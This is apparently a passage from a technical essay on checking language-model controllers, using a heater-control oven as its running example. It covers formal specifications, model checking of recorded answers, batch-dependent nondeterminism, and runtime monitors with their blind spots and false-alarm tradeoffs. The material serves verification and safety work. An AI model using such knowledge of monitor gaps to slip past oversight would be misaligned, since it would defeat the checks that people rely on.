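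That comparison is essential because the proof cannot catch a misreading of the English. Suppose the model misreads the oven policy and writes a specification that requires the heater to be off *above* 170 °C. It then writes a function that tests for 170 °C and proves that the function meets the specification. Lean correctly accepts the proof, which shows only that two formal objects written by the same model agree, not that either matches what the author of the English wanted.

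Experiments by Bhat and colleagues suggest that the English policy can be the weakest part of the process. On a benchmark of 114 telecom support tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-30B succeeded 32.2% of the time without checkers and 42.1% with checkers derived from the policy document. The researchers looked at a few of the agent's runs and found that the document was incomplete. For instance, it allowed a customer to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB, so even a flawless translation would have produced the wrong rule. Adding rules for such gaps raised the success rate to 71.1%.

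With additional checks derived from each task's instructions, the success rate reached 87.7% using human-validated Python checkers and 83.8% using policy checkers written in Lean with automatic proofs. The Lean version therefore saves a good deal of human work with a modest drop in performance. Its proofs guarantee that the code is consistent with the specification, which the success rate does not measure.

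### Checking the translation with its author

Only the policy's author knows what the English sentence was intended to mean, so the practical checks are all designed to show the author the formal rule in a form that doesn't require reading formulas.

Boundary examples are the most direct way to check the rule with the policy's author. A program compares the reference rule with plausible alternatives, finds inputs on which they differ, and turns these into questions such as "The heater is off and the reading is exactly 140.0 °C. Should the heater come on?" or "The oven has just restarted at 150 °C. Should the heater be on or off?" Random examples can easily miss these differences. "On at or below 140" and "on below 140" differ on only one of the 4,002 inputs, and 100 random inputs would include it with a probability of only 2.5%. For a requirement, the example is a short run, such as "The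 oven reaches 160 °C and the heater goes off two steps later. Is that acceptable?" The answer narrows the four interpretations of the two-step sentence to two. This method only covers alternatives that someone has thought of. For example, nobody would have asked about a missing temperature reading without first noticing that "otherwise" covers it. Authors may also answer carelessly, or discover that they never had a view.

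Independent translations can reveal alternatives that nobody had listed. Two engineers, or two models, translate the same sentence, and a program checks whether the results are equivalent. For the oven rule it can compare all 4,002 inputs, and for temporal formulas it can use standard algorithms. If the translations disagree, the program provides an example to show the author. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because translators can share a mistake. In the 40-requirement trial of Bayat and Jungers, 46% of individual answers were correct. If errors had been independent, all ten answers to a requirement would have been wrong only about 0.2% of the time, but the combination of all ten failed to capture the intention for 20% of requirements. Using different models, or a person and a model, should help, but a sentence that strongly suggests the wrong reading may mislead them all.

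In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the original sentence describes the formal rule in English, and the author compares the two texts. This can expose gross errors, such as a rule that requires the oven to always be hot. But the description can repeat the ambiguity that caused the error. The formula for "off exactly two steps from now" could easily be translated as "the heater must be off in the next two steps", which matches the original sentence almost word for word, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

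Having a model compare the texts doesn't avoid this problem. Cheng and colleagues check their generated policies with natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. Such judgements are easy to get wrong, as their own discussion shows. They describe "Children may watch television on weekends" and "Children may not watch television on weekdays" as equivalent. Taken literally, though, the first sets no rule for weekdays and the second sets none for weekends. They are equivalent only if a default covers the days that each leaves out, and a formal rule has to state that default.

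## Model checking what the language model actually does

Even with a perfect translation of the oven's policy into a formal rule, a proof about the rule doesn't show that the language model follows it, because the model might deviate at a few readings. If the model has few enough possible inputs, an engineer can test every one, record the answers, and model-check those answers instead of the rule.

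### Asking every question once

The engineer starts by holding constant everything that can influence an answer, including the prompt, the model's weights, the decoding settings, the software and hardware that run the model, and the parser with its retries and fallback. Together these produce the executed policy, so changing any of them can create a new policy that needs a new check.

The next step is to list the inputs. The oven's prompt contains a reading and the last action. With readings to a tenth of a degree, there are 4,002 possible prompts, the same combinations counted earlier. At one answer per second, the model answers them all in 67 minutes. If it must also handle missing readings, there are only six more prompts, covering one, two, and more than two missing in a row.

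The result is a table with one command per prompt. The engineer can compare it line by line with the reference rule to find every point where the model departs from the rule. The engineer can also test the requirement directly by combining the table with the oven equation into a *transition system*, a list of states with arrows to their possible successors. For example, the state "150.0 °C, heater on" has an arrow to 150.5 °C if the command in the table is "on" and to 148.5 °C if it is "off". The model checker then follows the arrows from every permitted starting state.

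Suppose the model answers "off" for every reading from 95.0 to 99.9 °C and follows the rule everywhere else. A coded relay that is right at 94.9 and 100.0 is also right in between, but a language model receives the digits as text, and its answers may be inconsistent from one reading to the next. The fault affects 100 of the 4,002 prompts, so the model still agrees with the rule on 97.5% of them.

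An oven that starts at 20 °C heats for 54 steps and reaches 95.4 °C. The language model switches the heater off, the temperature drops to 94.4 °C, and the language model switches the heater on again. From then on, the oven stays between about 94 and 96 °C. It never overheats, so the safety part of the requirement holds, but it never reaches the band from 140 to 160 °C. The oven therefore misses its deadline of 112 steps, and the checker returns the run as a counterexample. Without a deadline, the counterexample would have to be an infinite run, which the checker would return as a path that ends in a loop.

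A test that starts at 120 °C misses the fault. The oven heats up to the band and cycles there, so the model never receives a reading below 120 °C and its output matches the rule on every step, however long the test lasts. If someone later leaves the door open and the oven cools to 97 °C, it gets stuck near 95 °C.

A counterexample can have causes other than a wrong answer from the language model. Here the table shows a wrong answer at 95.4 °C, so the engineer needs a better prompt or a better model. The engineer then has to repeat all 4,002 queries, because a changed sentence in the prompt can affect any answer. If every answer along the run agrees with the reference rule, the rule itself fails the requirement. The real oven may also be unable to produce the run, because the transition system only approximates the oven.

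### Making the transition system cover the real oven

The oven's temperature is continuous, whereas the transition system has 2,001 temperatures. Computing the next temperature from the equation and rounding it to the nearest tenth can produce false proofs. With the heater stuck on, the real oven climbs towards 200 °C, but above 195 °C it gains less than 0.05 degrees per step, which rounding removes. The rounded oven therefore stops at about 195 °C, and a checker would produce a false proof that the oven never exceeds 196 °C.

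The remedy is to *over-approximate*, which means including every move the real oven could make, even if this adds some it couldn't. The reading 145.0 stands for all temperatures from 144.95 to 145.05 °C. One step of heating takes these to between 145.50 and 145.60 °C, which can read as either 145.5 or 145.6, so the state needs an arrow to each. If a requirement holds on every path through this larger system, it also holds for the real oven, provided the equation is accurate.

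Measurement noise works similarly. If a reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 degrees, an oven at 139.9 °C may produce any reading from 139.6 to 140.2, and the checker has to allow every command the table lists for those readings. This adds arrows but no prompts, because the noisy readings are already in the table. With a correct relay and this much noise, the oven stays between 138.3 and 160.7 °C. An unmodeled disturbance of up to 0.1 degrees per step would widen each range of successors by 0.1 degrees on both sides. Delay adds states but no prompts, because the checker has to track any command still on its way.

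The extra arrows can cause false alarms. The checker might report that a heating oven stays at 195.1 °C forever, because some temperatures that read as 195.1 °C still do one step later. If the engineer replays such a run with the equation and finds it impossible, the usual fix is to use a finer grid. This problem doesn't arise in the oven's working range, because each step there changes the temperature by at least 0.35 degrees.

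Over-approximation only helps with errors that someone has put a bound on. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of language-model agents in the physical world, points out that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if its view of the state is wrong or an action has an unexpected effect. For example, if the oven's thermometer came loose and read 30 degrees low, a verified controller would overheat the oven.

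### Small models on a frozen lake

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that automates this kind of check. The environment is a *Markov decision process*, a transition system in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. Three functions make up the policy:

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$$

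The encoder $I$ turns a state $s$ into a prompt that describes the task and the current situation. The language model $f$ generates a response, and the parser $O$ extracts an action from it. If the parser finds no valid action, it can substitute a default, which counts as part of the policy under test.

The tool queries the model only in reachable states. It begins at the starting state, gets an action from the model, and adds the states to which that action can lead. It then does the same for each new state until no more appear. Since the model has chosen an action in each of these states, only the outcomes of those actions are left to chance, and the result is a *Markov chain*. For the faulty oven, this method would need fewer than 100 queries to expose the trap from a start at 20 °C. However, the result doesn't cover states that the exploration never reached.

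The Markov chain goes to Storm, a model checker for systems with probabilities. To find the probability $x_s$ of eventually reaching a bad state from state $s$, Storm solves the equations

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The value is 1 in bad states and 0 in states from which no bad state is reachable. Unlike a simulation, this covers every possible run, and the answer is exact up to a small numerical error. Storm can also work with probabilities known only to lie within a range, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain, which is useful when nobody knows exactly how often a disturbance occurs.

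Gross and colleagues tested five small models on their own computer, along with a baseline that had learned each task by trial and error. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 by 4 grid of ice to the opposite corner while avoiding four holes. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of each failure, with the number of states reached in parentheses.

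| Policy | Falls into a hole | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0.98 (17) | 0 (6) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.97 (17) | 1 (11) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 0.96 (17) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.96 (17) | 0 (11) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral, 7B | 0 (4) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 (14) | 0 (252) | 0 (130) |

On this grid, an agent that picked its directions at random would fall in with a probability of about 0.986, so four of the models did hardly better than chance. Mistral's probability is 0, but its policy cannot reach the goal, because it reaches only 4 cells and the shortest path from start to goal has 7. Its policy must answer "up" in every cell of the top row, since no other policy on this grid reaches only four cells and never falls in. The agent therefore pushes against the edge and slips sideways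 forever.

The oven stuck at 95 °C and the stalled rolling mill of Siboni and colleagues have the same problem, which a check that also requires progress would expose. The probabilistic logic that Storm accepts can express such a check as the probability that the agent avoids the holes *until* it reaches the goal. This probability is 0 for Mistral's policy.

The zeros in the other columns need the same caution. The taxi's prompt mentioned only the position, the fuel level and the gas station, so the models couldn't have picked up passengers. The baseline's 252 states reflect a much richer task. The trader's prompt told the models to grow the trader's capital to 50, but the property that Storm checked covered only bankruptcy.

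Almost all of the computing time was spent waiting for the models' answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each answer, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The other models that reached 17 states took 3 to 14 seconds. The method requires a deterministic policy with no memory beyond the current state. The oven's relay meets this requirement because its prompt includes the last action.

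### Newer models, and a warning about accuracy

We can't infer much about current models from the Frozen Lake scores, because all five models were small even by 2025 standards and Gross and colleagues didn't try to find good prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated their direct test with frontier models, but a related experiment gives some idea of the progress since then.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of a small neural network from a formal description of the environment. The network chose the actions, and Storm checked it. In all 18 runs, on versions of the same three tasks, the first network achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. On Frozen Lake, this is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal. The 2025 baseline, which fell in 18% of the time, was therefore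 about as good as a policy that heads for the goal can be.

This doesn't show that the two models would do equally well if they chose each action themselves. They had the complete environment description and time to work out a plan. Frozen Lake is also a well-known benchmark, so their training data may have included solutions.

The experiment's more useful finding is that percentage agreement with optimal actions doesn't reliably predict whether a network completes its task. On the taxi task, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both of their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. In another run, the taxi also had to keep a fuel reserve whenever it carried a passenger. One network met this requirement with probability 1 despite being right in only 37.9% of states. A round of corrections raised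 its accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Given Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in one more round.

Changing the task slightly could also expose hidden faults. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check couldn't have revealed this difference, because the episode always ended after the second job.

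### Checking the text instead of the answers

Another line of research converts written instructions into an automaton and model-checks the automaton. An *automaton* here is a set of states with rules for moving between them and for which action to take on each move. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, GLM2FSA.

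The program starts by asking a language model (GPT-3 at the time) for numbered steps for a task such as crossing the road. A conventional parser finds the verb phrases and keywords like "if", "wait" and "until". Each step becomes a state in an automaton, and the keywords determine the transitions out of that state. The program then combines the automaton with a hand-written model of the environment, and the model checker NuSMV tests the combination against temporal-logic requirements. If the check fails, a person can use the counterexample to improve the prompt, or the program can ask the language model to break steps into smaller ones and try again.

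This shows whether the written instructions, as the parser understood them, meet the requirement on the modeled plant, which is only one of the three questions in the previous section. It doesn't show whether a language model that receives the instructions during operation will follow them.

The oven shows how far the parser's reading can differ from the model's. Suppose the policy has three numbered steps:

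1. If the temperature is at or below 140 °C, turn the heater on.
2. If the temperature is at or above 160 °C, turn the heater off.
3. Go to step 1.

GLM2FSA treats "if" as an instruction to wait at that step until the condition becomes true. From a cold start, its automaton behaves like the relay. But if it starts at 150 °C with the heater already on, it waits at step 1 for the temperature to fall to 140 °C, the heater stays on, and the oven climbs to 200 °C. A language model that receives the whole policy again at every reading does not track which step it is on, and it would probably turn the heater off at 160 °C. Checking the automaton would therefore reveal a fault that the executed policy may not have and, if the policy were worded differently, could miss one that it does have.

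The vocabulary is another weak point. The instructions may use the phrase "no cars are coming" where the environment model uses "road is clear". Yang and colleagues used the language model to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing, so the formal result depends on an informal judgement. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar dependence for robots, where a plan that is correct by construction is correct only relative to its specification, its grounding (the link between symbols and real objects) and its model of the robot's actions.

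Later work changed how the automaton is built. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) adds each action's preconditions and effects and connects the automaton's conditions to camera images. *RepV* (2025) starts from plans written as Python programs, which a parser can convert mechanically into an automaton. In *LAD-VF* (2025), the language model writes the automaton itself, and the share of violated specifications, such as 3 out of 15, serves as a score for improving the prompt. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) has a model translate both the plan and the properties it should satisfy, so one misunderstanding can affect both translations.

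A more important change is to let the automaton control the system. In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) do this for a character in the video game Minecraft. GPT-5.5 judges whether sequences of events are consistent with an instruction, and a learning algorithm builds an automaton from its answers. Corrections come from failed runs in the game and sometimes from a person. One automaton represents a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another represents a restriction, such as sleeping at night. The program combines them into a controller that permits only sequences that both accept.

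This controller found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule in all five trials. Two agents that wrote ordinary programs never did both in the same trial, even with an added check for the rule. That check ran only when a program returned control, so a long program could keep running into the night. Five trials is a small sample, but this explanation doesn't depend on the sample size.

In CEDAR, the automaton issues the commands, so no language model can fail to execute it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the guarantee is exact for the learned automata but doesn't certify that they capture every part of the original sentence.

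### When the same prompt gets a different answer

If the model itself stays in the loop, the check is valid only if the model repeats its recorded answers. Greedy decoding doesn't ensure this. The model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, come from long sums of rounded numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on which two numbers are added first (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

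Other users' requests can change that order. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and how the server splits up the sums depends on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab. They argue that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because no random choice is involved.

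Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations of graphics processor (GPU) type, GPU count and batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. Models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. A longer answer has more places where a token can change, and everything after the first change may differ. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, a single prompt produced the same text alone and in a batch of 32, but different text from the 58th token onward in a batch of 8.

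The oven's answer is a single token, so it is much less exposed to such changes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's token choices at 32,640 points in text, processing each text once alone and once in a batch of 32. In float16, a 16-bit number format, 62 choices (0.19%) changed. In every case, the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart. When they compared number formats on one GPU, 320 choices changed in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit format.

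They also found that one model was completely repeatable at a text length of 512 tokens but not at 384 with batches of 8 or 16. The results of a repeatability test therefore apply only to the lengths and batch sizes tested.

An engineer can try to remove the variation by running the model locally, one request at a time, on the same hardware and software as in the check. Shared servers need software whose sums don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software for one widely used system. Users of a commercial service usually can't control any of this. Gross repeated every experiment three times because cloud inference isn't guaranteed to be deterministic even at temperature 0, the setting that removes random sampling.

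The other option is to include the variation in the check. While querying the 4,002 prompts, the program records the gap between the logits for "0" and "1". If the gap is small, the program adds arrows for both answers to the transition system. Suppose all the small gaps are at readings from 139.0 to 141.0 and from 159.0 to 161.0 °C. The oven then stays between about 137.5 and 161.5 °C once it is in the inner band, so the safety part of the requirement still holds.

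The liveness part doesn't hold, because the checker finds a run in which the model answers "off" whenever a heating oven reads between 139.0 and 139.9 °C, so the oven stays just below the band forever. Such a run may be very unlikely, but the recorded gaps don't rule it out. The engineer could change the prompt so that the model answers more consistently at these readings, or lower the bottom of the inner band to 138 °C if the process allows it.

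Whether a gap is small depends on the number format. For their Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty would want a gap of at least 0.09 in float16 and 0.75 in bfloat16. These thresholds are twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes they measured, so larger changes can still occur.

If the program samples answers at random instead of decoding greedily, each prompt has a probability for each command, and the oven behaves as a Markov chain that Storm can analyze. For a one-token answer, the model's output gives these probabilities directly. Longer answers have too many variants to list, but *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds by extending the most probable partial answers first, until every unfinished one is less likely than a chosen tolerance. It handles one prompt at a time, so it doesn't reduce the number of prompts to check.

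### Too many prompts to ask

That number grows quickly. Five sensors with 100 levels each give 10 billion combinations, and a model giving one answer per second would need 317 years to go through them. Memory also increases the number. If the oven's prompt contained the last three readings instead of one, there would be 16 billion possible prompts. If it contained the whole conversation so far, or notes typed by an operator, the number of possible prompts would have no practical limit.

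Coarser inputs can reduce the number of prompts. If the program rounds the oven's readings to whole degrees before putting them in the prompt, 402 prompts remain. Five sensors with five levels each, such as "very low" to "very high", give 3,125. The rounding is then part of the controller, and the transition system has to cover every temperature that a level stands for. The program could even tell the model only whether the reading is at or below 140, at or above 160, or in between. This leaves six prompts, but ordinary code then makes almost all of the decision. Replacing free text with a menu of 20 approved notes would give the oven 80,040 prompts without the rounding.

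Where none of this is acceptable, the engineer can test a random sample. If the model answers wrongly on a share $p$ of prompts, it gets $n$ independently drawn prompts right with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 correct answers and no wrong ones, the largest $p$ that we can't reject at the 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

The error rate is therefore probably below 0.3%. For other sample sizes without errors, the bound is close to $3/n$.

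This result is much weaker than it may seem. For the five sensors, 0.3% of the prompts is 30 million, and for the oven it is 12. Wrong answers to only eight prompts can stop the oven from heating properly. Suppose the model wrongly answers "off" at the eight readings from 130.0 to 130.7 °C, but only when the last action was "on". A heating oven gains about 0.7 degrees per step there, so it can't skip all eight readings, and it stays around 130 °C indefinitely. A sample of 1,000 random prompts has about a 14% chance of missing all eight. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one prompt in 4,002 is wrong would take about 12,000 random draws, three times as many queries as testing every prompt once.

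The calculation also assumes independent draws, but successive steps of a run are not independent. Once the oven has settled into its 56-step cycle, the model gets the same 56 or so prompts about 18 times each in 1,000 steps. If the model's answers are repeatable, the repetitions add no information. The test covers about 1.4% of the prompts, and the 0.3% bound doesn't apply.

Many separate runs with random starting temperatures and disturbances are better, because the engineer can count each run as one draw and test the requirement itself. If 1,000 independent runs all meet it, a further run drawn in the same way fails with a probability of at most about 0.3%, again at 95% confidence. This bound is more useful than one on agreement with the rule because it covers the oven's behavior. But it holds only if the random starts and disturbances resemble those in operation, and a 0.3% failure rate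 may be far too high for a dangerous plant.

### Running the table instead of the model

After the engineer has asked all 4,002 prompts, the oven can run without the model. The model's answers fit in a table of about 500 bytes, which a cheap microcontroller can search almost instantly. The table gives the same answer every time, whatever the batch size. The model checker's result applies directly to the table and already accounts for any strange answers the model gave.

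Direct control then becomes a form of authorship, with the advantages of verified generated code. The operator can still edit the policy in English. After each edit, the program reruns all the prompts, checks the new table against the requirement, and installs it only if it passes. In the meantime, the oven keeps running on the old table.

Exhaustive checking is much less useful for a model that stays in the loop, because if the inputs are few enough to check, the model's outputs can be stored in a table and used in its place. Most loops that need a model during operation have inputs too varied to list, such as an operator's free text or a camera image, so they can't be checked exhaustively.

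## Monitoring the loop while it runs

If a loop's inputs are too varied to list, nobody can check every answer the model might give in advance, but a runtime monitor can check each one as the model gives it.

### From a formula to a monitor

*A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) defines a monitor as a finite automaton that reads a run step by step and outputs "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run meets the requirement, "violated" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise.

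For the oven, each observation consists of a temperature reading and whether the heater is on. Take the rule that whenever the reading is at or below 140 °C, the heater is on within two steps:

$$G\big(\text{reading} \le 140 \rightarrow F_{\le 2}\,\text{heater on}\big)$$

The deadline is the longest delay the oven can tolerate, as calculated earlier. The monitor needs four states. It starts idle and begins a two-step countdown when the reading is at or below 140 °C with the heater off. If the heater comes on in time, the monitor returns to idle. If the countdown runs out, it moves to "violated". Cold readings during a countdown don't need countdowns of their own, because the first deadline comes earliest and turning the heater on once meets them all.

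Suppose the oven is cooling and the model wrongly keeps the heater off:

| Step | Reading (°C) | Monitor's state | Answer | Degrees above 135 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141.0 | Idle | Undecided | 6.0 |
| 1 | 139.6 | Two steps left | Undecided | 4.6 |
| 2 | 138.2 | One step left | Undecided | 3.2 |
| 3 | 136.8 | Violated | Violated | 1.8 |
| 4 | 135.4 | Violated | Violated | 0.4 |
| 5 | 134.1 | Violated | Violated | −0.9 |

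The alarm comes at 136.8 °C, two steps before the oven falls below the 135 °C limit. If the first reading were 140.1 °C, the oven would cool through 138.7, 137.3 and 135.9 to 134.6 °C, and the alarm would come at 135.9 °C, only one step before the oven falls below the limit. Whatever acts on that alarm has to intercept the "off" command before it reaches the heater.

The monitor for this rule never returns "satisfied", because the model could always break the rule later. Once the monitor returns "violated", its verdict never changes. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that any continuation of a run that has violated a requirement also violates it. The program therefore has to log the alarm and restart the monitor, or it will miss the next violation.

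The same rule can also be written in terms of past observations, so that the monitor raises an alarm if the reading two steps ago was at or below 140 °C and the heater has been off since then. This version needs only the last three observations. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) uses this kind of rewriting, called pastification, for rules with a deadline.

The automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid building the whole automaton. After each observation, their program rewrites the formula into a requirement on the rest of the run. After the reading of 139.6 °C, for example, the remaining formula is "heater on at one of the next two steps, and the original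 rule from then on". The program reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen after a violation has already become certain.

### Measuring the margin

The three answers don't distinguish an oven at 150 °C from one at 135.1 °C. *Signal temporal logic* extends temporal logic to measured quantities and gives each formula a numerical margin. The margin of "at least 135 °C" is the temperature minus 135. An "and" takes the smaller of two margins and an "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over all steps and "eventually" the largest, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out. For the oven's outer band, this gives

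$$\rho = \min_k \, \min\big(T(k) - 135,\; 165 - T(k)\big)$$

A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative; a margin of zero is inconclusive. In the trace, the margin falls from 6.0 to −0.9 degrees. While the oven is still running, the margin so far is only an upper limit on the final one, because a later reading can lower it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Seshia and colleagues, 2015) shows how to compute margins for unfinished runs, and *RTAMT* (2020) describes a software library that does this during operation.

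An engineer can set an alarm to go off when the margin gets too small. With a correct relay and no delay, the oven stays between 138.6 and 160.4 °C once it is cycling, so the margin never falls below 3.6 degrees. An alarm set at 2 degrees would go off at 136.8 °C in the trace, just as the two-step rule does. The alarm needs no information about the heater.

But the same margin in degrees can leave different amounts of time before a violation. An oven that has cooled to 2 degrees above its lower limit crosses that limit in one or two steps, while one that has heated to 2 degrees below its upper limit takes five or six. Signal temporal logic also has a time margin, which measures how far events could shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes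 both kinds of margin.

### Why no monitor can confirm that the oven settles

Stability requires that the oven eventually settles, meaning that from some step on it stays in the intended band. A monitor can never return "satisfied" or "violated" for this requirement, because after 1,000 steps outside the band the oven might settle on the next step, and after 1,000 steps inside it might leave.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) sorts formulas by whether a finite record can confirm or refute them. A finite record can confirm "eventually $p$" but not refute it, refute "always $p$" but not confirm it, and do neither for "infinitely often $p$". "The oven settles" is the negation of "the oven is outside the band infinitely often". *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) proves that if a monitor can work for a property, one can also work for its negation. No monitor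 works for "infinitely often", so none works for settling.

One substitute is a deadline, such as the 112 steps in the oven's requirement, but it delays detection. With the model that wrongly answered "off" from 95.0 to 99.9 °C, the oven is stuck from step 54, but the monitor can't report a violation until step 112.

The other substitute is to require progress at every step, using a Lyapunov function. The relay oven has no equilibrium, so let $V(k)$ be the distance in degrees from the reading to the band of 140 to 160 °C, with $V(k) = 0$ inside it. Whenever $V(k) > 0$, the monitor requires

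$$V(k+1) \le \max\big(0,\; V(k) - 0.5\big)$$

A correct relay meets this condition. Below 140 °C with the heater on, the oven gains at least 0.6 degrees per step, and above 160 °C with the heater off, it loses at least 1.6. Rounding both readings to a tenth of a degree can reduce the measured change by at most 0.1, which leaves at least 0.5. If the oven starts at 20 °C, $V$ is 120, so a run that passes every check reaches the band within 240 steps. Without the fixed minimum of 0.5, the gains could keep shrinking, and the oven could approach 130 °C forever without reaching the band.

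The stuck oven fails this check at step 55, 57 steps before the deadline, when it cools from 95.4 to 94.4 °C. The trace fails it at 138.2 °C, one step before it fails the two-step rule.

A monitor this sensitive also raises alarms that the requirement doesn't justify. The check fails when a command arrives one step late, even though the oven tolerates the delay, and when there is a disturbance such as an open door. If each reading can be wrong by 0.3 degrees, an oven that is heating correctly just below 140 °C may appear to gain nothing in one step. Comparing readings five steps apart would remove most of these false alarms but delay the true ones.

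### What to watch

An engineer can monitor the text the model returns, the commands, the heater or the temperature. In the trace, the usual choices perform very differently:

| What the monitor checks | What it catches | What it misses | Alarm in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output form | Anything other than 0 or 1 | Every wrong 0 or 1 | None |
| Agreement with the reference rule | The first wrong command | A mistake in the rule, or a heater that ignores its command | 139.6 °C |
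| Physical limits | A dangerous temperature, whatever the cause | Everything that leads up to it | 134.1 °C |
| Switching rate | Rapid switching on and off | A heater that stays on or off | None |
| Answer time | Late or missing answers | Wrong answers that arrive on time | None |

The agreement monitor gives the earliest warning, but it needs a coded rule running alongside the model, and a rule that covers every case could control the oven without the model. The monitor is more useful when the code covers only part of the model's job. For example, a model that also reads operators' notes should match the relay whenever there is no note. Many disagreements are harmless because the oven can tolerate a threshold that is off by 2 degrees, so a single disagreement is better treated as evidence about the model than as an emergency.

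A correct relay leaves at least 13 steps between switches, so a shorter gap can trigger the switching alarm. The oven stuck near 95 °C switches at every step, and this monitor would detect it at step 55. Overrides by an operator or a fallback controller also count as switches, so the program has to record the source of each switch.

The alarm for answer time should go off when the current command is based on a reading three steps old, the age at which the oven can drop below 135 °C.

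### Predicting a violation with a learned model

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed *ProbGuard* to predict violations by learning from recorded runs how the system usually behaves. They intended it for language-model agents, but it works with any controller whose states a program can observe.

First, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, and the program discards all other detail.

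The program then counts how often one abstract state follows another in the recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In the paper's stove example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%. The program can also add one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that a transition missing from the recordings doesn't get probability zero. The result is a Markov chain, like the ones Storm analyzed in the previous section.

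The program looks up the current abstract state, computes the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe one, and raises an alarm if this probability is below a threshold $\theta$. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the program adds a warning to the model's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, and the model then decides what to do. In another mode, the program stops the agent instead.

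For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown automaton. The printed automaton starts its countdown one step too high. On the oven trace, it would report the violation of the two-step rule at 135.4 °C instead of 136.8 °C, halving the two-step lead. The error hardly matters in the driving experiment, where a step is a tenth of a second.

That experiment used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned a chain from 30 simulated runs per scenario, then measured how many seconds before each violation the alarm came:

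| Scenario | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

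The paper's longest warning lead, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms don't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Only $\theta = 0.3$ looks usable, but at that threshold the lead was under a second in three of the seven scenarios. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, and the paper suggests running it every 0.5 to 1 second, so some of those warnings could arrive after the violation. The paper doesn't report how many safe runs were used to calculate the false-alarm rates.

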